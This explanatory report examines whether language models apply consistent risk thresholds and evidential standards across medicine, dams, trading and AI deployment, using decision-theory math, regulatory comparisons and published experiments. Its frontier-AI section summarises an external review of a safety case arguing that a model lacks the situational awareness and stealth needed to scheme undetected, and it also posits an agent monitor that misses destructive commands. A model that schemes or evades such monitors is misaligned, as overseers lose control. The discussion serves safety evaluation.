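# Consistency of language models' risk tolerance across medicine, infrastructure, finance and AI deployment

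## What it means to apply the same standard in different domains

People now ask large language models whether other systems are safe enough to use, often before the safeguards are complete. For example, a hospital, utility, bank or software company describes a system, what could go wrong and what protection exists, and asks for a recommendation. Risk tolerance is the highest chance of failure that a decision-maker accepts for a given benefit and loss. A model's risk tolerance is consistent across domains if it stays the same when the subject matter changes but the facts relevant to the decision don't. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting evidence on whether models are consistent in this sense.

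The same decision can arise in all four domains. A model has to approve or hold back an automated system with a partial safeguard, meaning one that covers only some failures or whose effectiveness is only partly established. A hospital wants to switch on a pump that sets drug doses by itself, with a limiter that blocks overdoses only for the drugs in its library. A dam operator wants software to control the gates, with a backup sensor that engineers have tested only at ordinary water levels. A trading firm wants a system to adjust its traders' position limits, with a check that blocks oversized positions in some markets but not all. A company wants an AI agent to make changes on its live servers, with a monitor that stops some destructive commands but misses an uncertain share of them.

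### What "approve" and "hold" mix together

Suppose a model approves the trading system but holds the pump. It may estimate that the pump is more likely to fail, which is a difference in perceived risk. It may count an injured patient as a heavier loss than a bad trade, which lowers the pump's approval threshold, the failure probability above which approving is expected to do more harm than good. Or it may judge the risk and the stakes to be the same but require more testing of the pump. That is a difference in evidential standard, which is how much evidence a decision-maker requires before accepting that a risk is below the threshold.

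Medical researchers separated judging a risk from deciding how to act on it well before anyone tested language models this way. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor facing a sore throat, who has to judge how likely a streptococcal infection is and then separately decide whether antibiotics would do more good than harm. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this separation in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. In scenarios about drone flights, emergency-room cases and investments, six models and 100 people first rated how risky the situation looked and then chose an action. Comparing choices made at the same risk rating distinguishes a model that misjudges the danger from one that is willing to accept it.

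A model can have a confidence threshold for answering questions even when nobody has given it one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was as likely to answer a question as to decline it when its confidence was 38.6%. This figure describes how the model acts on its confidence, not how accurate that confidence is.

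### Deriving the approval threshold

Let B be the benefit when a use of the system goes well, L the loss when it fails, and p the probability of failure. Holding the system back brings nothing and costs nothing. Approving it brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. The expected value of approving, meaning the average outcome with each result weighted by its probability, is therefore

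(1 − p)B − pL.

This is greater than zero when

p < B/(B + L).

With a benefit of 1 unit and a loss of 999, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Only the ratio of benefit to loss matters, so any unit works if both are measured in it. A benefit of 10 and a loss of 9,990 give the same threshold.

Medicine has used this algebra for decades in what is called the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If treating a healthy patient counts as a "failure", this is the same rule as treating when the probability of failure is below B/(B + H).

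The threshold for acting depends on the stakes, which vary widely within a single field. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria on fairly weak suspicion, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. There is therefore no single medical threshold to compare with a financial one. The threshold also depends on values. In the version that Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as another needs the disease to be twice as probable before accepting treatment, even though both apply the same rule to their different losses.

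*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for a model that must either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. If a wrong action is R times as bad as asking for help, the model should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − 1/R. In the running example, holding back forgoes 1 unit, and a failure leaves everyone 1,000 units worse off than a success would have. R is therefore 1,000 and the required confidence is 99.9%, which is equivalent to the 0.1% threshold for failure. The paper also shows that a model that overstates its confidence acts as if its confidence threshold were lower by the same amount. In this example, a model that is overconfident by 0.1 percentage points will approve systems that fail in up to 0.2% of uses, twice the proper limit. Someone who sees only its answers would think it was more risk-tolerant.

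### A safeguard that may or may not be good enough

Suppose each of the four systems would fail in 0.5% of uses without its safeguard, which is five times the 0.1% threshold. A safeguard that catches a share c of these failures leaves a failure rate of 0.5% × (1 − c), so it has to catch at least 80% of them to bring the rate down to the threshold.

| Share of failures caught | Remaining failure rate | Expected value per use |
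|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | −4 units |
| 60% | 0.2% | −1 unit |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.025% | +0.75 units |

Suppose the available tests show only that the catch rate lies between 60% and 95%. The approval threshold of 80% falls inside that range, so approval would do clear harm at the low end and clear good at the high end. Two decision-makers who agree on every number in the table and use the same threshold can still decide differently if their evidential standards differ. If the best single estimate is 85%, the remaining rate is 0.075%, and someone who goes by that estimate approves, while someone who wants even the bottom of the range to be above 80% withholds approval.

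A decision-maker can also gather more information before choosing. If the catch rate is equally likely to be 60% or 95%, approving right away has an expected value of −0.125 units per use, and holding has a value of zero. Learning the true rate first, and approving only if it is 95%, has an expected value of 0.375 units per use, before accounting for the time and resources the test takes. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar approach in medicine, with two cutoffs. Below the "test threshold" a disease is too unlikely to pursue, above the "treatment threshold" the doctor treats without further tests, and in between the doctor investigates. An experiment that offers a model only "approve" and "hold" leaves out the option to investigate, so a "hold" may mean only "test it first".

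### What the evidence costs

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a 0.1% threshold takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three."

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety tests of AI models and gives the exact figure as 2,995 trials. A tester who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% needs about 4,600. A model could therefore use the same threshold in two domains but different evidential standards, by requiring about 50% more trials in the domain where it is more careful. Common test sets are much smaller than either number. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a clean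 run on it bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, which in the running example would not rule out even the rate with no safeguard.

Drug safety researchers use the same arithmetic. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the plan for a study of the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such cases in a population like this one even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

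By the same method, a tester who sees one failure needs roughly 4,700 trials in total to keep the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies that software has learned by trial and error, finds that the required number of trials rises quickly as the observed failure rate nears the limit. A much looser target, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, takes about 45 trials without a failure.

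Testing the safeguard directly can take far fewer trials than testing the whole system. If engineers can provoke failures on purpose and the safeguard catches 14 in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 80% of such failures. This can replace a test of the whole system only if the 0.5% base rate is right and the provoked failures resemble those that would occur in use. Those are big assumptions for the dam's backup sensor, which has never been through a flood.

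A clean record can also be worth less than its length suggests:

- The trials may not be independent. If testers write their prompts from templates, 25 to a template, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group shrinks 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 880, by the rough correction that Kaur uses.
- The test conditions may differ from those of use. Without some reason to think that the two are alike, zero failures in one place no matter how often puts no limit on failures in the other.
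- The testers may not have looked hard. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched for them, and for how long.

Two scenarios can show a model the same test record without giving it equally good evidence, because the strength of that evidence also depends on what happens after approval. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. For a four-step task with ten failed attempts at each step, it calculates how many further attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

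How much evidence is enough also depends on the stakes and on what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Kaur considers a case in which releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. A test with no failures then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 trials to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A decision-maker who is initially more confident that the model is safe needs fewer trials. A difference in the evidence demanded therefore doesn't show inconsistency by itself, but it does if the stakes and the prior information are the same.

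### Measuring the attitude to risk itself

The threshold B/(B + L) assumes a decision-maker who cares only about expected value. Most people care about more than that, and models may too. Risk attitude is how a decision-maker chooses when facing a given perceived risk, and it ranges from averse through neutral to seeking. Economists usually measure it with simple gambles.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure payment in tokens, an abstract currency, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 10 tokens. The researchers varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens and asked 50 times at each amount. They then estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds as good as the gamble, by finding the point at which it chose both options equally often. The risk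 premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, so it gave up 2.43 tokens of expected value to avoid the gamble. GPT-5.6 scored 9.49, which counts as neutral because the payments moved in whole tokens and a model that switches between 9 and 10 scores about 9.5.

The same idea applies to approving a system. With B = 1 and L = 999, approval has an expected value of 1 − 1,000p. A risk-neutral decision-maker approves whenever this is above zero, which means whenever p is below 0.1%. One who requires a premium of half a unit to accept the risk approves only when p is below 0.05%. The second decision-maker's risk tolerance is half the neutral threshold, even though the two agree on the facts.

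Mikaelson and colleagues raise two cautions about such measurements. First, a low certainty equivalent may reflect dislike of risk, or the chooser may value the second ten tokens less than the first ten. Second, a model's choice in an even-odds gamble may be weak evidence of how it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the kind that matters for the pump and the dam.

### When two decisions are really the same

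Two decisions are structurally equivalent if they differ only in subject matter. The following have to match:

- the options, including any chance to ask for more tests or to run a limited trial;
- the probability of failure, both for each use and over the planned number of uses (at 0.1% per use, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is 63%);
- the benefit of success and who receives it;
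- the loss from failure and who bears it;
- the evidence, including how the testers got it and how far it applies to actual use;
- reversibility, meaning whether anyone can withdraw the system or repair the damage after a failure.

A domain label is the wording that places a decision in medicine or finance without adding any fact relevant to it. If changing only the label changes a model's answer, the model is applying different standards.

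In practice, it is hard to change a decision's domain label without changing anything else. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of choosing between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, where the stakes depend on whether the units are dollars or doses of life-saving medicine. Four doses are of little use to a patient who needs ten to recover, so for that patient the gamble is the cautious choice. Settings also bring obligations that the numbers leave out, such as a doctor's duties or the law on pension funds, and regulators ask for different kinds of evidence in different fields. A familiar kind of system also has a track record, which is itself evidence. A vignette, a short realistic scenario that poses a decision, has to specify these details, or a model will fill them in using background knowledge of, for example, pumps and dams. Doing so may be sensible, but it means the model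 is answering a different question in each setting.

Mikaelson and colleagues first recorded the choices each model made when given only numbers, then compared its choices in scenarios with that baseline. The size of the difference is the model's domain sensitivity. It includes all effects of the scenario, even those of reasonable inferences, so a high value does not by itself show a double standard.

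### Equal thresholds, equal evidence and equal rank

A model has equal thresholds if it switches from "approve" to "hold" at the same failure probability in all four settings. It has equal evidential standards if it accepts the same test record as sufficient in each. Neither kind of consistency guarantees the other or makes the standard a good one. With these stakes, a model that tolerated a 5% failure rate in every setting would be dangerous even though it was consistent.

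Many studies measure a weaker kind of consistency, which is whether models keep the same order of risk tolerance across domains. Suppose model A accepts failure rates up to 0.1% for the pump and 1% for the trading system, while model B accepts 0.05% and 0.5%. Model A is more risk-tolerant in both domains, so the ranking is stable, but both models accept a failure rate ten times as high for the trading system as for the pump. Sun and colleagues report this kind of consistency for five of their six models, which kept their relative positions across drones, triage and investment. This result helps when choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether any one of them applied the same threshold in all three tasks.

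A model can rank as the most or least cautious in every domain without applying the same standard in each. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides a possible example. Four models decided whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system in one of five fields, including healthcare and financial fraud. In every field, a successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and calling it off scored 0, so launching was better than calling it off only if the chance of failure was below 40%. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected most often and OpenAI's o3 least often in every field, but each model's inspection rate varied by 10 to 16 percentage points across fields.

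## Why regulators demand different evidence in each domain

A model that requires more proof for a pump than for a trading system may only be doing what regulators do. American agencies set different tests for drugs, reactors and bank software, and they differ in what they allow while a safeguard is unfinished. Some of these differences have good reasons, and a model that followed those reasons would not be applying a double standard. Others are left over from old accidents and political fights.

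### Drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug helps patients. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025) explains that under accelerated approval, which is for serious or life-threatening diseases, the FDA may rely on a substitute measure, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit." A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The FDA has to judge whether the evidence meets this standard, which does not specify a probability of failure.

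The company must still run a confirmatory trial to provide the missing evidence. A major criticism of the program is that companies often finish these trials late or not at all (Al-Faruque, *Accelerated approval*, 2025). Congress has given the FDA more power over the timing, and in January 2025 the agency wrote in draft guidance that it "generally intends" to require that the trial be underway before approval (Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval*, 2025). The draft doesn't specify how far along the trial has to be. The FDA will look at enrollment and the number of active sites but has set no minimum share of patients (Citeline, *Accelerated Approval*). If an adequate trial isn't feasible, the FDA won't consider accelerated approval (RAPS, *Accelerated approval*).

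The agency therefore accepts weak evidence mainly when someone can replace it with strong evidence. A dosing pump is a medical device and would go through a different FDA process, but the same principle could apply. A hospital could then switch on the pump with its incomplete limiter if a study of the uncovered drugs had already begun, but not if nobody could run one.

### Nuclear plants and safety controls

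In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two health objectives that quantify acceptable risk from nuclear plants, as described in its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk that Americans face from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

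Nobody can observe risks that small directly, so the NRC's staff use targets for the plant. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the containment, treated as a partial safeguard, should fail in no more than a tenth of such accidents. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one large release in 100,000 years, the same figure the NRC (1997) proposed as a baseline for large early releases.

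Even the core damage target is too low a frequency to confirm from operating records alone. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or three centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. Engineers instead estimate the frequency using probabilistic risk assessment, which models how equipment fails in combination. The NRC compares the mean estimate with its objectives, but it also wants engineering arguments that don't depend on the probabilities and an account of the uncertainties. In 1990 it decided that the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

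The working targets are also significantly stricter than the health objectives, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. A plant that only just meets the targets would be well within the objectives, so inferring the NRC's tolerance for deaths from its core damage target would give the wrong number.

An applicant for a reactor license has to show that the reactor is safe. Part 53, the new licensing rules for advanced reactors, lets applicants propose their own measures of risk. These measures and the objectives that go with them must be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety" (eCFR). The 1986 health objectives are one option. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough." The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes this approach because applicants gain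 flexibility but can't be sure what the NRC will accept.

Once a nuclear plant is running, part of the burden of proof shifts to the NRC. To order an upgrade beyond what adequate protection requires, the NRC must find that the upgrade would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. But if equipment that is already required falls below its minimum performance, a rule in the eCFR requires the operator to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the plant's technical specifications allow.

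Many other industries grade safety controls by "safety integrity level." Pilz's *IEC 62061* lists one such standard's limits for controls that work continuously. The limit is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and fewer than one in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years of nonstop running, at level 3. Controls that act only in emergencies, like the dam's backup sensor, are graded by their chance of failing when needed. That chance has to be below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 100 at level 2, so a sensor whose chance of failure had to stay below 0.1% would need level 3.

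A control's level depends on its design as well as its calculated failure rate. If between 60% and 90% of its failures either leave the equipment safe or set off an alarm, a design that can't survive a single fault is limited to level 1, however low its calculated failure rate. A design that can survive one fault can reach level 2, and one that can survive two can reach level 3. The failure limits cover only random hardware faults, so they don't limit the chance of a mistake in the dam's gate software.

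### Bank models

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the guidance on statistical models that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not specify a failure probability. Under the guidance, a bank should test a model more rigorously if the model is complex or if much of its business depends on it. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes should also challenge the model. The bank decides what is adequate for its own risks.

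Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance allows for exceptions, such as an urgent business need. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank in the trading firm's position could switch the system on only in markets where the check on oversized positions works, and finish testing it for the others later. Banks also hold capital, their owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected, so a bank can survive some of a model's mistakes.

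The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is non-binding guidance aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. If a large bank replaced a statistical model with an AI agent doing the same job, the job's risks would remain, but the guidance would no longer apply. The bank would have to work out suitable controls itself. Regulators plan to ask for public comments on how banks use such systems.

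### Frontier AI

Some AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Each critical level has an alert threshold set below it. If a model stays under that threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level.

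A developer can also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind wrote one for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

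Six outside reviewers examined the argument for three months, working about one day a week each. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) credits the company with being unusually explicit about its reasoning, but lists serious gaps:

- The safety case did not define "severe harm." The reviewers had to supply a definition of their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
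- It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not analyze whether the evidence was strong enough for the harm at stake.
- It did not explain what would make the argument expire, even though developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that Gemini supposedly lacked.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or only as research, which makes the safety case hard to compare with a reactor license. A separate body rules on a reactor applicant's argument, whereas the developer here chose what its own argument had to show, and the reviewers had no power to block anything. The safety case also sets no threshold like the 0.1% in the running example, so nobody could check whether an AI agent with a leaky monitor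 met one.

### Reasons for unequal standards

The strongest argument for requiring different evidence in each domain is that the facts behind the decisions differ, which can change the approval threshold, the amount of evidence worth collecting before approval, or both.

The evidence regulators demand depends partly on who bears the loss and whether they agreed to it. A patient who takes an unproven drug accepts its risks in the hope of getting better, but people living below a dam may never have been asked about its software. Counting harm to people who didn't consent as twice as bad would raise the loss in the running example from 999 units to 1,998, which halves the threshold to 0.05% and roughly doubles the number of clean trials needed.

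This argument applies to particular people, not whole fields. An unconscious patient hasn't agreed to take a risk, while a professional investor has. The bank guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, but a bank's losses can also affect people who never chose the risk.

**Reversibility and speed of detection.** If a failure can be repaired, the loss is smaller and the threshold is higher. If the operator can quickly spot a bad system and withdraw it, less evidence is needed in advance because the first uses provide some. For example, if the operator plans 1,000 uses of the safeguard that is equally likely to catch 60% or 95% of failures, approving it for all of them has an expected value of −125 units. If the operator would discover a bad safeguard after 100 uses and withdraw it without further loss, the expected value rises to +325 units, because the loss from a bad safeguard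 is limited to 100 units. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the current evidence justifies approval only in the second.

Trading errors can cause severe harm within minutes, even though trades look more reversible than overdoses. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind safety case use this incident to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth.

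Testing a system before use means losing the benefit a good system would have provided in the meantime. In the example above, holding the system back for a test loses 0.375 units per use forgone, while learning from live use loses 0.5 units per use until the operator finds out whether the system is good. Testing first is therefore better unless the test would take more than a third longer than learning from live use. This supports accelerated approval for a fatal disease, where a full trial can take years, but it doesn't justify skipping a one-day test of an AI agent's monitor. If patients also deteriorate while they wait, holding a treatment back has a negative value rather than zero, and the threshold rises.

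Thousands of pumps with the same software error can fail together, whereas pumps with separate mechanical faults will fail at different times. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. A clean record from many sites is weak evidence about a shared error that only a rare condition would trigger, so more testing, and more varied testing, is needed when failures can be correlated.

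Whether correlation changes the threshold depends on how the decision-maker values large disasters. If 1,000 sites each have a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one, whether they fail separately or all together. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. Applied as an exponent, this coefficient makes 1,000 simultaneous losses count as almost 4,000 separate ones. The threshold for a fault shared by all 1,000 sites would then fall from 0.1% to about 0.025%.

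### The case that history and politics explain the differences

These reasons can justify unequal standards but may not explain why they exist. The same 1980 proposal compared deaths from nuclear power with deaths from coal. At the time, estimates of deaths from a coal plant's pollution ranged from 10 to 200 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, equal to the lowest estimate for coal, and a goal of fewer than two. Neighbors of a coal plant haven't consented to its smoke any more than neighbors of a reactor have consented to radiation, and a death is equally irreversible in both cases. The committee observed that society might be willing to spend more on reactor safety than on many other things.

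The timing of the rules supports the same conclusion. The committee recommended numerical safety goals in 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. In its 1986 policy, the NRC said that, apart from health and safety, core damage should be prevented because it could erode public confidence in nuclear power and make the industry less stable. The policy also proposed that large releases happen less than once in a million years of operation. When the staff tried to define a large release, they found that this target would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve. The NRC stopped working on the definition in 1993.

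Political pressure can also lower standards. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable." Pillsbury's *NRC Radiation Framework Revisions* (2026) traces the proposal to a May 2025 executive order by President Trump, who wants to quadruple US nuclear generation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*. The NRC (2026) says it is keeping the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Bank regulators cite industry feedback as one reason for their new guidance.

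A change with a political origin can still be sound. Older reactor rules required safety systems to keep working after the failure of any single component, without explicitly considering how much that component mattered to overall risk. According to the NRC's *Part 53*, the new rules replace this requirement with an assessment of the whole plant. That could bring the evidence regulators demand closer to the actual risk, as a consistent standard requires.

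Economists have looked for the same kind of inconsistency in spending. Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for hundreds of American interventions and adjusted them to be more comparable. The costs varied enormously, and controls on toxic substances typically cost far more than medical care. Critics including the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling replied that regulators had never put many of the most expensive toxin controls into effect, so their costs weren't evidence of what regulators had demanded. They also objected that counting only years of life saved leaves out other benefits, such as preventing nonfatal illnesses.

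Even without those problems, the comparison would be only indirect evidence about risk tolerance. Two regulators with the same approval threshold can face very different costs if one field's remaining risks are harder to remove. The coal comparison is better evidence because it holds the product constant and counts deaths on both sides.

Existing rules are therefore a poor standard for judging language models' decisions. If a model delays approval of the pump but approves the trading system, it needs to be able to justify the difference with a fact about the two decisions, such as pump failures taking longer to detect, rather than with medicine's usual strictness. The model can still warn a hospital that it needs a regulator's permission, but that legal advice doesn't settle whether the pump is safe enough.

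| Difference between two decisions | Does it justify a different answer? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls on people who did not agree to the risk | Yes, if their losses count for more | Threshold |
| Failures are easier to repair | Yes | Threshold, and evidence needed in advance |
| Operators can spot a bad system sooner and withdraw it | Yes | Evidence needed in advance |
| One fault could affect every copy at once | Yes | Evidence, and the threshold if large disasters get extra weight |
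| Waiting for tests does more harm | Yes | Evidence worth waiting for, and sometimes the threshold |
| Only the name of the field differs | No | Nothing |
| Regulators in one field are usually stricter, but the facts match | No | What is legal, not what is safe enough |
| One field recently had an accident with no bearing on this system | No | Nothing |

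## The view that a model carries one risk attitude into every domain

A model might apply the same degree of caution to every decision, regardless of the distinctions that regulators make. A hospital could then predict how a model would judge its dosing pump from how the model had judged trading systems. Sun and colleagues make the main case for this view in their July 2026 study, which describes risk attitude as a "model-level property" that persists from one task to the next.

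### How the study separates perceived risk from action

Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) did three tasks 100 times each, and 100 people did the same tasks in a browser:

- In the drone task, the model steers across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, which it has to infer from how far each move misses. After the flight it rates the danger from 0 to 100.
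- In the triage task, it watches a simulated patient's vital signs change over 9 to 12 updates. It rates the patient's risk from 0 to 100 and assigns one of five urgency levels.
- In the portfolio task, it sees recent prices for three assets with low, medium and high volatility, rates the market's risk from 0 to 100 and divides its money among them.

The rating is the model's perceived risk. The researchers then place the model's action on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Triage already has five levels, and treating a patient as less urgent counts as more aggressive. For the other two tasks, a clustering algorithm sorts the actions of all the models and people into five groups. Putting more money in the volatile asset counts as more aggressive, as does flying the drone with fewer up-and-down moves per forward move while the wind is blowing.

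For each model and task, the researchers fit an ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. It estimates the probability that the action Y is in category k or a more cautious one:

ln[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1 to 4.

Here x is perceived risk, the danger rating divided by 100. The θ values set the odds of each category when x is zero, and β sets how fast those odds change as x rises. The fitted β is negative, so a higher rating makes cautious actions more likely. For example, if θ₁ were −6 and β were −8, a model would take the most cautious action 12% of the time at a rating of 50 and 77% of the time at a rating of 90.

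These probabilities give an expected category, E(x), at each level of perceived risk. The study measures risk attitude by the area under this curve:

area = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

This is the average expected category over all ratings from 0 to 100. It can range from 1 to 5, and a lower number means a more cautious model. The researchers use a separate measure, β, for what they call risk sensitivity.

The area can't be read as an approval threshold, because two models with the same area can act differently at the same perceived risk. Suppose one model's expected category falls in a straight line from 5 at zero perceived risk to 1 at the maximum, while another's stays at 5 up to a rating of 50 and then drops to 1. Both have an area of 3, but at a rating of 40 the first model averages 3.4 and the second still takes the most aggressive action.

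### Five models in the same order, and one exception

Most models responded consistently when the researchers repeated identical conditions 30 times, clearing the model's memory each time. The standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4.5's danger ratings averaged only 0.2% of their mean. Qwen3-Max was much less consistent in the drone task, where the figure was 51.6%. The table shows how often each model chose its most common category when its ratings were similar, and its rank in each task from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

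| Model | Drone | Triage | Portfolio | Same choice at similar ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 80.3% |

The five models other than Grok 4 have the same order in every task, so their Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 to 1, is 1.00 (p = 0.017). Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in triage and investing. W for all six models, calculated from the same ranks, is 0.62, with a p-value of about 0.1. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings at a time on a scale from −1 to 1, is 1.00 for the six models between triage and investing but only 0.33 between the drone task and either of the others. Six models form 15 pairs, and the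 five that include Grok 4 reverse between the drone task and the other two, so tau is (10 − 5)/15.

The agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be due to chance. If each task ranked models at random, the probability that a given set of five would be in the same order on all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. If the researchers could drop whichever model they liked, the probability would rise to at most 1 in 2,400.

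Six models are still very few to generalize from. Even if they were a random sample, finding five of the six stable would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of stable models as low as 36%. All six also date from 2025, and Mikaelson and colleagues find that 2026 models tend to be more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones.

Noise doesn't seem to fully explain Grok 4's ranks, so it isn't a good reason to exclude the model. Its triage choices were erratic, with only 66% in the most common category, but in the portfolio task that figure was 97%, and Grok 4 was the most cautious model there too. Sun and colleagues suggest that some feature of the drone task changed its behavior.

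In the drone task, the model rates the danger after seeing how often it crashed, so its rating may depend on the actions it is supposed to explain. The wind also blows along the drone's route, so up-and-down moves can't cancel it, and a model may make them only to get around walls. Grok 4's score could therefore reflect how it steers rather than how much risk it accepts. However, if the drone score mostly measures steering, the other five models' agreement across all three tasks is also weaker evidence of a general risk attitude.

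A habit of giving high or low ratings could also produce a stable order. Suppose two models act identically in every situation, but one rates the danger at 80 whenever the other rates it at 60. At any given rating, the model with the higher ratings takes bolder actions, so the study would score it as more aggressive. If it gives higher ratings in all three tasks, it will rank as more aggressive in all three.

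The models' ranking by risk sensitivity changed between tasks. A model that responded more strongly than other models to rising danger in one task could respond less strongly than they did in another. This matters for approval decisions, because the level of danger at which a model switches from "approve" to "hold" depends on how steeply its response changes with danger as well as on its average response.

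The study also found that the models clustered in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. The narrower the band, the less differences in rank matter in practice. In October, however, the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) quoted Eric Jing Du, the study's corresponding author, as finding a "big variation" among models in follow-up work. Human experts who read the models' decision logs often misjudged how much risk a model would take, so users may not notice these differences without a test.

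### Equal rank and equal standards

Models can keep the same order of risk tolerance across domains even if each accepts ten times as much risk for a trading system as for a pump. The order can also reverse when each model applies almost the same standard in both fields. For example, three models might approve medical systems with failure rates of up to 0.100%, 0.101% and 0.102% respectively, and financial systems with failure rates of up to 0.102%, 0.101% and 0.100%.

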